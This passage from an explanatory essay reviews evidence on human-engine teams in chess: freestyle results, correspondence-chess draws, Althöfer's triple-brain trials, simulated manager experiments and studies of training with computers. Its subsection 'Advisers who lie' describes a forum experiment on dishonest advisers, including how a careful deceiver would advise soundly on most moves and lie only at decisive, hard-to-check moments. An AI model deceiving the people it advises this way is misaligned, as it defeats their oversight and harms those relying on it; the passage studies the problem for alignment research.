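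Move matching measures agreement with one particular engine, so the first result does not prove that the teams were stronger. A move almost as good as the engine's first choice counts the same as a blunder. Suppose a team matches the engine in 70 of 100 positions and loses 0.5 pawns in each of the other 30, while an unaided program matches it in only 60 but loses 0.05 pawns in each of the other 40. The team's average error is 0.15 pawns a move, compared with 0.02 for the program.

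The matching rate also depends on the positions played. If only one move saves a piece, almost any competent player will find it and match the engine. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, found that teams steered their games into such forcing positions more often than unaided engines did, much as people do when they play without computers. This would raise the teams' matching rate even if they played no better. Counting places in the top 100 also favours a group whose performances vary widely, because it ignores the poor ones.

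The error measure is a fairer guide to strength, but playing conditions still differed. The testing group CEGT gave the engines with the lowest errors two hours for the first 40 moves, while most freestyle teams had one hour for the whole game plus increments. The teams may therefore have been better than their error rates suggest, although many had faster computers.

Regan and colleagues also used move quality to estimate ratings for three of the freestyle finals. The brackets show ranges of two standard errors.

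| Games | All moves | First 60 moves only |
|---|---|---|
| Freestyle finals, 2007–08 | 3106 (3078–3133) | 3112 (3084–3141) |
| Unaided engines, 2007–08 | 2985 (2954–3016) | 3056 (3023–3088) |
| Unaided engines, 2013 | 3083 (3062–3105) | 3096 (3072–3120) |

The teams' lead over the engines of their time falls from 121 points to 56 when long endgames are excluded. Even the smaller lead is more than twice its standard error. But the engine figure comes from games between seven leading programs, so it reflects their average level, while many of the teams used Rybka, then among the strongest. The analysis also used Rybka 3 to judge the moves, which could have favoured teams that used earlier versions of Rybka.

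The paper concludes from the 2013 figures that the teams' advantage "does not survive to today". The figures show only that unaided engines had by then roughly reached the level of the 2007–08 teams. Teams using 2013 engines might also have improved, but no comparable freestyle tournament had taken place since 2008 to test this.

### What predicted success with an engine

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, followed 112 people who had played ordinary chess and also entered freestyle or engine tournaments, using games from 2000 to 2017. In the games they classed as centaur chess, both sides could consult engines. In engine chess, the programs played without intervention after people had selected and tuned them.

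Draws made up 39% of conventional games, 54% of team games and 77% of engine games. After adjustment for other factors, serious errors (moves far below the standard of Stockfish 10) were about a sixth as common in team games as in conventional ones. This is strong evidence of augmentation, since the same people made far fewer of these errors with an engine than without one.

Players' own chess strength mattered much less once they had an engine. In 4,929 conventional games, an extra 183 rating points raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points and cut the chance of losing by about 16. In 905 team games, the same difference had no detectable effect on winning but cut the chance of losing by about two percentage points. In 122 engine games, the player's rating had no detectable effect on winning or losing.

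Past success with engines predicted results better. Krakowski and colleagues rated players on their earlier results in team and engine tournaments. A player one standard deviation higher on this measure was 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a team game. In engine games, a player one standard deviation higher on the corresponding measure was 8.4 points less likely to lose. Players who had used a wider range of engines also lost fewer team games. The number of games they had played made no difference, so simple practice does not explain the pattern.

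The paper interprets this as a new human skill in working with machines, unrelated or even negatively related to ordinary chess ability. That would support the part of Kasparov's claim about weak players with a good process. But a player with an unusually fast computer or a large private opening book would also win repeatedly. The analysis accounts for the engine's rating and type but lists no control for hardware or openings. The effect in engine games also loses statistical significance in the 74 games for which the engines' ratings are known.

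The engines' own ratings did not predict results either. Most players could get one of the best programs free or cheaply, so nearly everyone used a similar engine, and the remaining differences in strength could explain little. The choice of engine could still matter, since an entrant who brought a ten-year-old program would presumably have lost.

Selection may explain some of the weak effect of human ratings. The average rating of players in team tournaments fell from 2462 in 2005 to 1928 in 2014, as stronger players left or weaker ones joined. But Krakowski and colleagues found the same weak effect in data from 2005 to 2008 alone, so selection is less likely to explain the whole result.

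None of these comparisons measures synergy, because teams and engines competed separately. The study shows which people did well in each format, but not whether a team would have beaten its engine. The data also end in 2017, before neural networks transformed the leading chess programs.

### When the advantage disappeared

In August 2014 Nakamura played a four-game match against Stockfish, which ran without its opening book or endgame tables. He had help from an old version of Rybka in the first two games, and an extra pawn but no computer help in the other two. He drew one game and lost one in each pair.

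Nakamura's program in this match was much weaker than his opponent's, so the result shows at most that he could not make up for several years of progress in engines. Two games are very few even for that conclusion. The match is often cited as evidence that a grandmaster could no longer improve an engine, but testing that would have required him to use the same version of Stockfish as his opponent, on the same hardware.

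Earlier that year, the website Infinity Chess held a larger test, the Freestyle Battle. According to a widely repeated tally, human-engine teams won 53 games and unaided engines won 42. If all 95 wins came in games between the two groups, equal opponents would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time by chance. Entrants could switch between the two modes from round to round. To count as a team, they only had to enter the moves by hand, so some of the "team" moves may have come straight from an engine.

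An unaided engine called Zor reportedly won Infinity Chess's Ultimate Challenge in 2017, with the best human-engine team in third place. The result fits the decline that theory predicts for human-engine teams, but a single tournament is weak evidence for it.

The teams' advantage in tournament play probably disappeared between 2008 and 2017. The records do not support a more precise date because comparable events stopped for almost six years in the middle of that period, and results in the next one were too close to show whether teams or engines were stronger. It is also uncertain whether the human players were responsible for the earlier advantage. Teams outscored engines in the sixth freestyle final, but no event tested whether people improved on the best engine available to them when it ran on the same computer with the same prepared openings.

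## Correspondence chess, where engines are allowed

Correspondence players have days to choose each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them consult engines throughout the game. An engine may propose every move, but a person submits each one and is responsible for it, including any typing errors. This practice has continued long after the freestyle tournaments ended, making it the longest-running open use of human-engine teams.

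Under the ICCF's standard time limit, each player has 50 days for every ten moves, and after 20 days on a single move, each further day counts double. Players also get 45 days of leave a year, so a world championship final can last nearly three years. When seven or fewer pieces remain, a player can claim the result from a tablebase, a database of the correct outcome of every such position.

If people can still improve an engine's play anywhere, it should be in correspondence chess. In the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, Alex Relyea argues that an engine plays little better after ten hours than after ten minutes, while a person can play much better.

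### How often anyone wins

A full world championship final has 17 players who each play one another once, making 136 games. ICCF's tables show 35 decisive games in *World Championship 24 Final* and 13 in *World Championship 29 Final*. *Lengthy Correspondence* (The Spectator, 2022) and *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, by the ICCF official Tani (2025), explain how the wins in later finals came about. Tani (2026) covers the final now in progress.

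| Final | Wins on the board | Other wins |
|---|---|---|
| 24th, 2009–12 | 32 | 3 by default |
| 29th, 2015–18 | 13 | None recorded |
| 32nd, 2020–22 | 1 | One clerical error; most of one player's games, apparently by forfeit |
| 33rd, 2022–25 | 0 | 10 after a player's death |
| 34th, 54% complete in August 2026 | 0 | None |

The figures for the 24th and 29th finals may include games lost to clerical slips, because the tables record only results. Even so, the share of games won on the board fell from about a quarter to less than one in a hundred in roughly a decade. The fields did not get stronger over that time. The 29th final was in category 13 on the ICCF's scale of average ratings, and the next finals were mostly in categories 11 and 12, where the weaker fields should have made more mistakes.

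No game in the 33rd final, the most recent to finish, was won through better play. Aleksandr Dronov, a three-time champion, died during the event, and ten of his opponents were given wins as a result. All the other games were draws. Those ten players shared the title with 8.5 points out of 16. The other six had drawn with Dronov, presumably in games that finished before he died, and scored 8.

The ICCF has since changed this rule. Under *ICCF Rules* (2026), adjudicators decide the unfinished games of a player who dies during an individual event, unless the player had lost a game on time in that event or had not yet made a move. If adjudicators had ruled Dronov's ten games drawn, all 17 players would have tied on eight points.

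In *Correspondence Chess*, a 2015 appeal for reform published by ChessBase, Arno Nickel put the draw rate in higher and top-level play outside the finals at 80 to 85 per cent. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) put it at around 98 per cent in many tournaments. On a forum, Relyea recalled an event with 54 draws and one win, and another member noted that the loser had blundered away a piece in a level position.

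Figures compiled by the former champion Leonardo Ljubičić showed no rise in draws among weaker players, those rated 1800 or below. Branko Radovanović discussed the figures in a 2021 forum thread, *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE* (NNUE is the type of neural network that Stockfish adopted in 2020). He expected the game to become unplayable above 2200 within five to ten years. Another contributor, Uri Blass, suggested that lower-rated players don't use engines or don't run them for long. If Blass is right, a player's rating partly reflects how much they use an engine, and results at lower levels are weak evidence of who can improve on one.

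### Edwards's case for the human player

Jon Edwards of the United States won the 32nd championship with two wins and fourteen draws. One of the two opponents he beat apparently entered the wrong move, and the other forfeited most of his games. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) acknowledges "considerable fortune" and bases his argument on older games, in which he says he saw further than the engines of the time, rather than on his championship win.

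Edwards's clearest example is his win against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, rated 2594. After 20 moves, material was level and they had reached a position discussed in a 2014 book on the opening. The book's only continuation for White was to castle. Engines favoured that line because it leaves White a pawn ahead, but it leads to an ending with queens and bishops of opposite colours. White's bishop moves only on light squares, so Black can block White's progress on the dark ones. Edwards judged the ending a certain draw.

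He instead moved a rook to b5, offering to exchange it. Cruzado Duenas took it, and Edwards recaptured with a pawn that no black pawn could now stop. Each player then took another pawn, so White had no material advantage for an engine to count. The bishops were still on opposite colours, but each side also had a rook, and on move 32 the players exchanged queens.

With the queens gone, White's king could walk across the board with little risk of a mating attack or endless checks. It went to the left-hand edge, came back through the centre and captured a pawn on the right-hand edge on move 66. That was the first material White had won since the rook move, 45 moves earlier. Cruzado Duenas resigned on move 77.

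Edwards describes the outcome as beyond the engines' horizon but "not outside the horizon of a hard-working human". He could not have calculated 45 moves either, but he knew that one type of ending was a draw and expected another to give winning chances, so he could discount an evaluation that favoured the extra pawn. The result does not prove that the rook move won by force, because Cruzado Duenas may have made a mistake later.

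In a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, Edwards had prepared a bishop move for move 12. It looked bad in a short search because Black seemed to win a piece, but four moves later White had a bishop sacrifice that turned the line in White's favour. Edwards calls the idea "human inspired and computer confirmed". A month after the game ended, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and chose a different move.

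An engine can easily look four moves ahead once somebody points it at the right line, so Edwards may mainly have saved computing time by directing the search. Against Cruzado Duenas, however, he relied on a judgement that differed from the engines' evaluations. Only much longer searches with the engines of the time could confirm that the two cases differ in this way. Edwards found both ideas while preparing before the game, when he could study an opening for as long as he liked. His opponents can now do the same with shared databases that hold an engine evaluation for nearly every opening move.

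His example from the final is a game against Sergey Osipov. He chose an opening that fixed the pawns in place and left room for long manoeuvres. He planned to lure one of Black's pawns down the board to b3 and then attack on the other side with both rooks. By move 71 the pawn had reached only b5. Edwards believed he could force it to b4, but only by playing more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules allow a player to claim a draw after 50. He tried another plan, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves. According to The Spectator, Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win one game, presumably this one.

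Edwards thinks such manoeuvring may be the main way people can still hope to improve on engines, now that engines use neural networks. His account is therefore better evidence that people once improved on engines than that they still do. He sees correspondence chess as an early warning for other professions.

### Whether the players still contribute

Michael Freeman of New Zealand, whose correspondence rating was 2530, had won about a quarter of his more than 500 games on the ICCF server. Between 2017 and January 2021 he won two games, one through a clerical error. "The engines have exceeded my chess skill," he wrote in *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE*. In the same thread, Brian Smith, who had given up correspondence play about twenty years earlier, compared it to strapping on jet engines in the water and claiming to outswim somebody.

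Yet Freeman thought some players still contributed. He cited a correspondence game that the Indian grandmaster Krishnan Sasikiran won with moves the engines had not selected, and he complained about newer players who "just parrot engine moves" and hardly use their time. One annotated win by a very strong player shows that such games were still possible, but nobody publishes the games in which a player rejected the engine's move and gained nothing or lost.

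Other players think the game itself explains the draws. Kaan, in *The 100 pct draw problem in ICCF (top) correspondence chess* (2022), argues that all top games end in draws if both players use the best engines and enter their moves correctly. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, had already written that all experts conceded that proper play should lead to a draw. *The future of chess* (2023), a report on a symposium at the ICCF's Amsterdam congress, points out that this remains unproved.

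The draw rate cannot settle this dispute, because a person who copies every engine move and a person who spends thousands of hours looking for better moves will both draw against sound play. The results do show that top players rarely lose by overriding the engine, either because they choose their overrides carefully or because they make hardly any.

Unaided engines on known hardware, playing at the same speed in the same events, would provide the missing comparison, but the ICCF has no such group. Freeman's "parrots" come close, but nobody knows which players they are. The ICCF has also had trouble establishing who is playing. *Report of the Rules Director* (Doren, 2025) describes a roughly two-month investigation that led to the closure of six fraudulent accounts. The rule that followed bans multiple accounts whether their owner runs them "manually and/or automatically".

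The older results are also harder to interpret because players differed in equipment and effort. Some winners of the 32 games decided on the board in the 24th final may have understood chess better, while others may have owned faster computers or left them running longer, and the tables don't record these differences. Hardware may matter less now, at least for avoiding defeat. A veteran player who posts as Ozymandias asks in the title of *Draws are getting cheaper, are 15W enough?* whether a 15-watt computer might be sufficient.

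### Attempts to make results matter again

The ICCF still attracts players at the lower stages of its championship. Entries for the preliminaries rose from 180 in 2025 to 221 in 2026. But the ICCF could find only 15 qualified players willing to enter the 34th final, and it has put off the 35th until 2027 in the hope of finding 17.

The ICCF has decided against bringing back rated chess without engines. A proposal for a separate engine-free rated division failed to win a majority in the Rules Committee, according to Doren. Since January 2026 the rules have stated explicitly that every rated event must allow computers. Organisers may still ban them in unrated events, according to skscr.cz's *Hlavni zavery Kongresu ICCF 2025* (2025), a Czech summary of the congress decisions. A ban would be hard to enforce, since everyone plays at home.

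Some reforms are meant to separate players whose games all end in draws. In 2024 the ICCF congress approved a tie-break called the "prediction criteria". Under the 2025 rules, a player in an ICCF-sponsored event that uses it no longer needs more wins than losses to take a prize or title. *Nachrichten vom Weltfernschachverband* (2025), the news page of the German federation (BdF), reports that the organisers of the Janko Bohak Memorial have adopted the system.

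Venceslav Rutar, a retired Slovenian physicist, proposed a scoring system that distinguishes between draws. A win earns five points and a loss none. In a draw, a player who finishes with more material gets three points and the opponent one, while equal material gives each player two. Nickel organised a test of the system with 13 titled players and 78 games, which began on 15 November 2025. Players are ranked by their ordinary scores, and Rutar's points break ties. When he announced the event, Nickel expected to wait months for the first results.

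Readers of Nickel's article saw problems with the incentives. One objected that the side with less material often has the better position, and predicted that players would avoid sacrifices and draw even more often. Another expected longer games, because a player one pawn down would play on to win it back. Rutar replied that White would have less reason to accept a quick draw, since an equal draw would count as a success for Black. Edwards's win over Cruzado Duenas illustrates the first objection. Castling would have given Edwards the extra pawn and, in a drawn ending, perhaps three points, but the better winning attempt gave up that pawn.

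Other organisers have changed the starting conditions. In 2022 the German server LSS began trial tournaments in which Black may not castle kingside but wins if the game is drawn. Nigel Robson, one of the players, reported that the games were demanding and that stronger players seemed to do better, though he had seen few results. Larry Kaufman replied that the newest engines appeared to favour White under these rules, so the rules may need adjusting as engines improve.

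The ICCF has also created a world title in Chess960, in which the pieces start in a shuffled order. Players cannot rely on prepared openings, and some starting positions give White a larger advantage. Freeman won about 25 per cent of his recent Chess960 games when he had almost stopped winning at ordinary chess. This suggests that the draws in ordinary chess depend partly on the usual starting position, although one player's record is not enough to tell whether the extra wins came from skill or from lucky positions.

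The most direct test uses the one-sided openings of the Top Chess Engine Championship. ICCF's *Unbalanced Openings Test Tournament 1 Section B* describes an unrated event run by the Welsh federation, with two sections of seven players rated above 2500. Play began in September 2025, and two months later none of the 42 games in Section B had finished. Harvey Williamson, one of the players, wrote in the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025) that it was nice to play where "99% of the games will not be draws".

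That many wins could be as uninformative as 98 per cent draws, since two players who take turns with a winning side finish level.

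## Experiments with mixed teams

Freestyle and correspondence players choose how to work with their engines, so their results rarely show what the person contributed. An experimenter can define that contribution in advance by giving the person one narrow job. In the longest series of such trials, the person chose between two moves that two engines had proposed.

### Althöfer's triple brain

Ingo Althöfer, a German mathematician and club player, began the series in 1985. He called the team a Dreihirn, or 3-Hirn, German for "triple brain". He had noticed that chess computers made aimless moves when an opponent played quietly. The international master David Levy had exploited this in a 1984 match against Cray Blitz, then the computer world champion, by keeping positions closed until the machine weakened its own position. Althöfer thought a person could supply the missing plan. He borrowed the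 method from architecture, where a jury chooses among designs drawn by others.

*The "Dreihirn"* (Althöfer, 1985) sets out rules for a team of two chess computers and a person, called the coordinator. The coordinator enters the position into both computers and stops them when they seem to have searched for long enough. If they propose the same move, the coordinator must play it. If they propose different moves, the coordinator must choose one of the two. Althöfer meant to replace the person with a program once he knew what criteria to give it.

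These rules exclude some of the explanations that complicate the freestyle results. For example, the coordinator cannot win with a prepared opening idea that neither machine suggests. But a 3-Hirn still uses two computers instead of one, and the coordinator decides how to spend the thinking time, so its results do not completely isolate the effect of the coordinator's choice of move.

For the first trial, Althöfer used Mephisto II and Mephisto III, two portable machines rated about 1500, against eight local club players. The team won 7 games, lost 13 and drew none, perhaps because Althöfer always chose the sharper of two moves. The opponent in the first game was rated about 1850. If that rating was typical of the opponents, the team performed at about 1740, well above its machines, but with only 20 games, chance could shift the estimate by 150 points or more in either direction.

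The last game, against Axel Boldt, shows two ways such a team could go wrong. The computers disagreed on 21 of its 33 moves. Althöfer, playing White, had reached a winning position with two extra pawns. On move 25 he chose a queen capture over a knight check. A quiet rook move would have won directly, but neither computer had proposed it, so the rules would have barred him from playing it even if he had seen it. On move 28 he chose a knight move over the other computer's proposal, which would have left the position unclear. He had missed Boldt's reply, a queen sacrifice that led to a mating attack, and he lost the game.

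By the end of 1996, Althöfer had coordinated about 130 games at tournament speed. His rating had stayed between 1900 and 2000 until he gave up ordinary tournaments in 1993, while the engines' ratings ranged from about 1500 to above 2400. *Computer-Aided Go* (Althöfer, 2016) estimates that a team plays about 200 rating points above its engines, regardless of the coordinator's strength. A team with that advantage has an expected score of 76% against one of its own engines.

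In 1988 Althöfer also replaced the person with coin flips, which decided between the moves of two computers. This mixture played 16 games against each computer and scored 16.5 points out of 32, whereas a 200-point rating advantage would have yielded about 24. Random mixing therefore did not produce the gain, at least with that pair, which makes it more likely that the coordinator's choices did.

The 200-point figure is rough because the opponents included both people and computers, whose ratings come from different pools. Althöfer was the coordinator in all 130 games, so the games don't show whether a stronger or weaker player would have gained as much.

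He thought the coordinator's main contribution was strategic. The engines rarely made short-term blunders, but their proposals were close to random strategically, and a person could pick the ones that fitted a plan. This worked particularly well in endings with opposite-coloured bishops, the type in which Jon Edwards later overruled his engines in correspondence play.

The coordinator also had to know the engines. At a 1996 tournament Althöfer paired Rebel with M-Chess without practising first. He couldn't interpret M-Chess's evaluations and described the event as terrible. When the engines were of unequal strength, he worried that an attractive move from the weaker one might fail tactically, and he had no independent way to check. He preferred two solid engines whose evaluations he could compare.

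Later versions gave the person more moves to choose from. In one, a single engine listed its two best moves, and in another, called List-3-Hirn, two engines each listed several. Althöfer (1998) reports that he used List-3-Hirn to beat the grandmaster Artur Yusupov 5–3 at shuffle chess, a relative of Chess960. The win clearly shows augmentation, but it isn't evidence of synergy, because the engines might have beaten Yusupov without Althöfer.

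In *Intelligent Game Play by Robots* (2015), Althöfer dates the trials to 1985 to 1997 but doesn't say why they ended. Poor results were probably not the reason, since he had just beaten Yusupov and at the end of 1996 was looking for a sponsor for a 1999 match against one of the world's top three players. He later tried related formats with grandmasters, and from 2000 he worked on computer-aided Go.

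The results in Go were mixed. In the winter of 2014–15 Manja Marz, a leading German player with a European rating of 2280, teamed up with the program CrazyStone, whose rating Althöfer estimated at about 2300 on their notebook computer. Marz could play any move. The team won two of three games against an amateur rated 2380. It then lost to an amateur rated 2537 and, despite receiving a three-stone handicap, to a professional. Althöfer concluded that people need a lot of experience to read an engine's analysis screen properly.

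Gerhard Knop had more experience and far more time. He had been a middling tournament player, with a best grade of about 4 kyu. On a correspondence server, where he used several programs, he reached 9.4 dan and ranked second, behind a bot and three grades ahead of the next player. That was far above his unaided level, but nobody measured what his programs would have scored alone.

In September 2015, Althöfer hoped that teams of amateurs and programs would beat the best Go players before 2020, and that programs would do so on their own before 2027. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol six months later. Go may have had almost no period like the one in chess, when for more than a decade people could usefully coordinate engines stronger than themselves.

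### Simulating the choice between partners

A human player in a centaur team forms an opinion about the best move and decides whether to trust that opinion or the engine's. Althöfer's rules removed the first task. Shoresh and Yonatan Loewenstein kept both tasks but gave them to separate programs, which let the researchers run thousands of games and change one part of the team at a time.

Maia, a neural network trained only on human games to predict the moves people make, took the place of the human player, in the version that imitates players rated about 1900. The machine partner was Leela, which had learned only from self-play. Both played without search, choosing a move directly from the network's output. This kept Maia humanlike but made Leela much weaker than the engine that plays grandmasters after starting without one of its knights.

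At each turn the two networks each proposed a move, and if the moves differed, a third program, the manager, chose between them. The opponent was a weakened Stockfish. Each team played 1,000 games, playing each of 500 opening positions once as White and once as Black. In the first experiment the two partners were about equally strong.

| Who chose the moves | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
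| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team, with Stockfish 14 as manager, shallowest search | 0.48 |
| Team, with Stockfish 14 as manager, best result | 0.50 |
| Team, with the trained manager | 0.54 |
| Team, with the approximate oracle | 0.80 |

Choosing between the partners at random gave a score between those of Leela and Maia, much as Althöfer's coin flips had. All the other managers achieved synergy. By the Elo formula, the best Stockfish manager raised the team about 70 points above Maia alone, and the trained manager raised it about 100. The 100-point gain is half of Althöfer's estimate, but he had more information than these managers, including both engines' evaluations and expected lines.

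Stockfish was a surprisingly poor manager. With its deepest search, it would have scored 0.94 against the same opponent playing its own moves, but as a manager it never got the team above 0.50. Weak proposals can't fully explain this, because the oracle scored 0.80 choosing between the same two partners.

The more important reason is that Stockfish evaluated each proposal as if it would play the rest of the game itself. Suppose a sacrifice wins 90% of games if the right follow-up comes next and 20% otherwise. Stockfish would always find the follow-up, so it rates the sacrifice above a quiet move that wins 60% of games. If the team finds the follow-up only 30% of the time, the sacrifice wins only 41% of games and the quiet move is better. Shoresh and Loewenstein call this a "curse of knowledge", a term from economics for an expert's tendency to overestimate what others know.

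The trained manager learned from game results. Whenever Maia and Leela proposed different moves in a training game, the program played the game out twice, once from each proposal, with the current manager making the later choices. It then trained a new manager on the outcomes and repeated the process. The manager received only the position, whose turn it was, castling rights and checks, without the two proposed moves, so it had to learn which partner to choose in which kind of position.

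Its advantage over Stockfish is less certain than the synergy. The paper puts the difference between 0.54 and 0.50 at nearly three standard errors, but seems to treat the Stockfish manager's score as exact. If each score is an estimate from its own set of 1,000 games, the difference is about two standard errors.

To see whether a person could learn the trained manager's rule, the researchers compared the positions where it chose Maia with those where it chose Leela. When it chose Maia, the opponent tended to have less material and fewer legal moves. But the differences were small across the 15 features of this kind, and a simple weighted sum of the features chose the same partner every time. A deep network that combined the features in more complicated ways did achieve synergy, with a score of 0.47. The manager had therefore not learned a rule of thumb like "trust the human in closed positions".

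The manager learned some chess during training. Its network gave more attention weight to pieces under attack than to other pieces, though nobody had taught it how pieces move. It gave no extra weight to the squares involved in Maia's or Leela's moves, so it was probably not predicting their proposals and judging them. The paper infers from this that someone with no knowledge of chess would probably fail as a centaur, while someone much weaker than the engine might succeed. The inference is tentative because researchers dispute whether attention weights show how a network reaches its decisions.

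### What the oracle knew

The gap between 0.54 and 0.80 probably overstates the synergy a real manager could still gain, because the approximate oracle could test moves against an exact copy of its opponent, which no real manager could do. At each disagreement, it played the game out from both proposals, using the stronger partner for its own side and the copy for the other, and chose the proposal that led to the better result. Its choices therefore took into account how this particular opponent would reply, mistakes included.

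This foreknowledge would raise the score even if neither partner understood anything the other did not. Suppose each possible continuation wins 40% of the time, by luck. A manager who could see how two continuations would end, and choose between them, would win 64% of games, and one who could choose among three would win 78%. In a game with many disagreements, the oracle has many chances to find a continuation that happens to win.

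Some of the gap therefore reflects foresight about one opponent, and only the rest reflects knowledge that a better manager could have used. The experiment does not separate the two, but running the oracle on two networks of the same type and strength could. If that team also scored about 0.80, the difference between human and machine play would explain little of the result.

The same caution applies to the unequal teams. Shoresh and Loewenstein kept Maia unchanged, replaced Leela's network with three successively stronger ones, and strengthened the opponent each time so that Leela alone still scored about half. At the mildest level of inequality, both practical managers still achieved synergy, and Stockfish now did better than the trained manager. At the two higher levels, neither achieved synergy, but the oracle's team still beat Leela alone.

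This comes close to testing the idea of a moving complementarity boundary, because the weaker partner stayed the same while the engine improved. The practical gain disappeared, as expected if the boundary moves. The test was imperfect because the opponent also got stronger and the trained manager had fewer examples of useful moves by Maia to learn from.

The oracle gave Maia relatively few decisions in these teams. The paper infers that the weaker partner's contribution came from a few decisive positions, which would explain why the other managers had trouble finding them. But the oracle always assumed that the stronger partner would play the rest of the game, which may have biased it towards that partner's moves. If the inference is right, a person supervising a much stronger engine would almost always have to let it play, and would have to recognise the rare exceptions without being told.

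Maia is a limited substitute for such a person. It matches human players' moves a little over half the time, more often than other engines do, and it shares some human habits, such as favouring captures, checks and castling. But it reacts to each position afresh. A human player can calculate, follow a plan for twenty moves, remember that the engine has misjudged a type of ending before, or move the pieces on an analysis board and ask the engine again. The successful freestyle teams did all of this. Real people might therefore do better than the simulated team, though they might also do worse because they tire, run short of time and overrate their own ideas.

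The managers had also trained or worked with one fixed pair of partners against one known opponent. A centaur player faces new opponents and changes engines every year or so, and would have to relearn when to trust each new engine.

### Engines built for a weaker partner

If a strong engine's choices suit only an equally strong player, it may be better to change the engine than the person. Karim Hamade and colleagues tried this in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), again using versions of Maia as the weaker partner. They tested the teams in two formats that force both partners to contribute.

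In the tag-team format, a coin flip before every move decides which partner plays it, and the two can't consult. The strong engine has to leave positions that its partner can handle, because it may not get the next move. In hand-and-brain chess, a format popular with online players, one partner names a type of piece and the other decides which move to make with it. If the engine names the knight because one knight move is very strong, its partner may choose a bad knight move instead.

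The researchers built three kinds of engine for these games. One searched ahead as Leela does, but used Maia to predict the weaker players' moves. Another looked only a short distance ahead and chose the move with the best expected result, given Maia's likely replies. The third learned by playing many games of the format alongside a weak partner. Teams with these engines outperformed teams with Leela, although Leela was stronger in ordinary chess.

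Leela failed as a partner for the same reason that Stockfish failed as a manager. Its search assumes that an equally strong player will make the following moves. It will enter a position where only one line of play wins, and a coin flip can then give the next move to a partner who cannot find that line.

Some of the advantage may have come from exploiting the weak player on the opposing team rather than from helping the partner. An engine that predicts weak players' moves can set traps for an opponent as well as protect a partner. Both count as skill in these formats, but only protecting the partner would matter to a person who wants a useful assistant.

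These formats also don't test for synergy. Each forces the engine to share decisions with a much weaker player, and a strong engine would almost certainly do better alone. The experiment compares engines as partners when they have to work with another player. This is relevant to work that a person must partly do themselves, but much less relevant to tasks they could hand over entirely.

Experiments with people are needed to find out whether they would accept such a partner's choices. Simulations can't answer this question, because Maia plays the same way whatever its partner has just done. *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess* describes a project that pairs people with AI systems in the second format. Kevin Yang, a biopsychology student and US national master, studies how players weigh their confidence in the AI and how their trust changes during a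 game. The project won a 2025 research award from Chessable, a chess training site.

### Advisers who lie

In all these experiments the stronger partner was trying to win. A person who relies on a more capable AI system may not be able to assume that it shares their goal. In 2023 members of LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI risk, tried a chess version of this problem. *Lying to chess players for alignment* proposed that a weak player face a stronger opponent with the help of three advisers, all much better than both players. One adviser would be honest, and the other two would secretly try to make the weak player lose.

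The weak player can't calculate well enough to judge the advice directly, and voting doesn't help because two of the three advisers are lying. But the player can let the advisers criticise one another. If the honest adviser points out that a proposed move loses a rook in two moves, even a beginner can check this. The player can't check an objection about a weak pawn that will matter in thirty moves, and so has to decide whom to believe.

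During the game, the player also becomes suspicious of an adviser whose move loses a piece. A careful liar would therefore give sound advice for most of the game, perhaps on 39 moves out of 40, and lie only in a position where one error decides the result and the refutation is hard to see.

The LessWrong members played too few games to measure how well people cope with this. Suppose a player would win 10% of games without advice and 25% with it. The player would lose three games in a row 73% of the time without advice and 42% of the time with it, so three losses would be only weak evidence that the advice didn't help. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about a hundred games with advice and a hundred without. A few games could reveal only a very large effect, such as a player going from almost always losing alone to almost always winning with advisers.

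The number of players matters more than the number of moves, because the decisions within a game are not independent. Once a player decides which adviser is honest, most later choices follow from that one judgement. Counting individual decisions would still provide more data. A player who trusted advisers at random would side with the honest one about a third of the time, and a single game offers dozens of decisions to compare with that figure.

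Such trials also need two comparison groups. Giving the same player three honest advisers would show how much the lying worsens the player's results. Giving the player no advisers would show whether advice of such mixed quality is worth having. It might not be, because, in terms of the override condition, two dishonest advisers can create many chances to spoil a good move, and they choose the moments when spoiling one does the most harm.

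Althöfer's method would be especially vulnerable to a machine that was trying to lose. He relied on both computers to avoid gross short-term errors, so he only had to judge which move fitted a plan. With such a machine, he would have had to check the tactics himself, and by the mid-1990s his engines were much better at tactics than he was.

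## What players learned from superhuman programs, and the errors they found in them

A person can correct an engine only if they understand the game well enough to recognise a bad move. Engines could help people develop that understanding, because anyone can now practise against an opponent stronger than any local rival. But engines could also teach people to repeat moves without understanding them.

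### Practising against early chess computers

Manufacturers began selling chess computers in Western Europe in 1977, but players in the Soviet Union had practically no access to them until 1989. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka used this gap as a natural experiment, comparing how tournament players' ratings changed in both regions from 1970 to 2000 as computers became available. They controlled for each player's age and for changes that affected everyone in a given year. Their working paper reports a sample of more than 50,000 players and 1.6 million games in one place, and about 20,000 players and 500,000 games in another.

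Access to chess computers raised a player's rating by about 11 points. Between two equal players, that lifts the expected score from 50% to about 51.6%. The estimate covers everyone in a region, including people who never used a chess computer, so those who practised with one probably gained more. Western players pulled ahead after 1977, and the gap closed after 1989.

The timing alone is weak evidence, because much else changed for Soviet players around 1989. The differences between players are more convincing. Only players weaker than the best computer on sale at the time gained, as one would expect if they were learning from a stronger opponent. Players also gained more in countries with few chess events, where human practice partners were presumably scarce. Early computers always began with the same move as White, so people usually took White against them, and should have improved more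 with White if they were learning from the computers. Their moves did improve more with White than with Black, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Players with access to chess computers were worse at exploiting their opponents' mistakes. Gaessler and Piezunka examined games between Western and Soviet players and counted roughly the worst tenth of moves as blunders. An opponent's blunder raised a player's chance of winning, but by less if the player had access to chess computers. Their explanation is that computers don't get tired or lose concentration, so people who practised against them met fewer human mistakes. The journal version, *Training With AI*, reports both the players' improvement and this gap in what they learned.

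The study did not test whether people could spot the computers' errors. But if players learn to exploit mistakes by encountering them, someone who trains with a very reliable program will also get little practice at noticing its errors. Gaessler and Piezunka suggest that a program might train players better if it occasionally blundered as people do.

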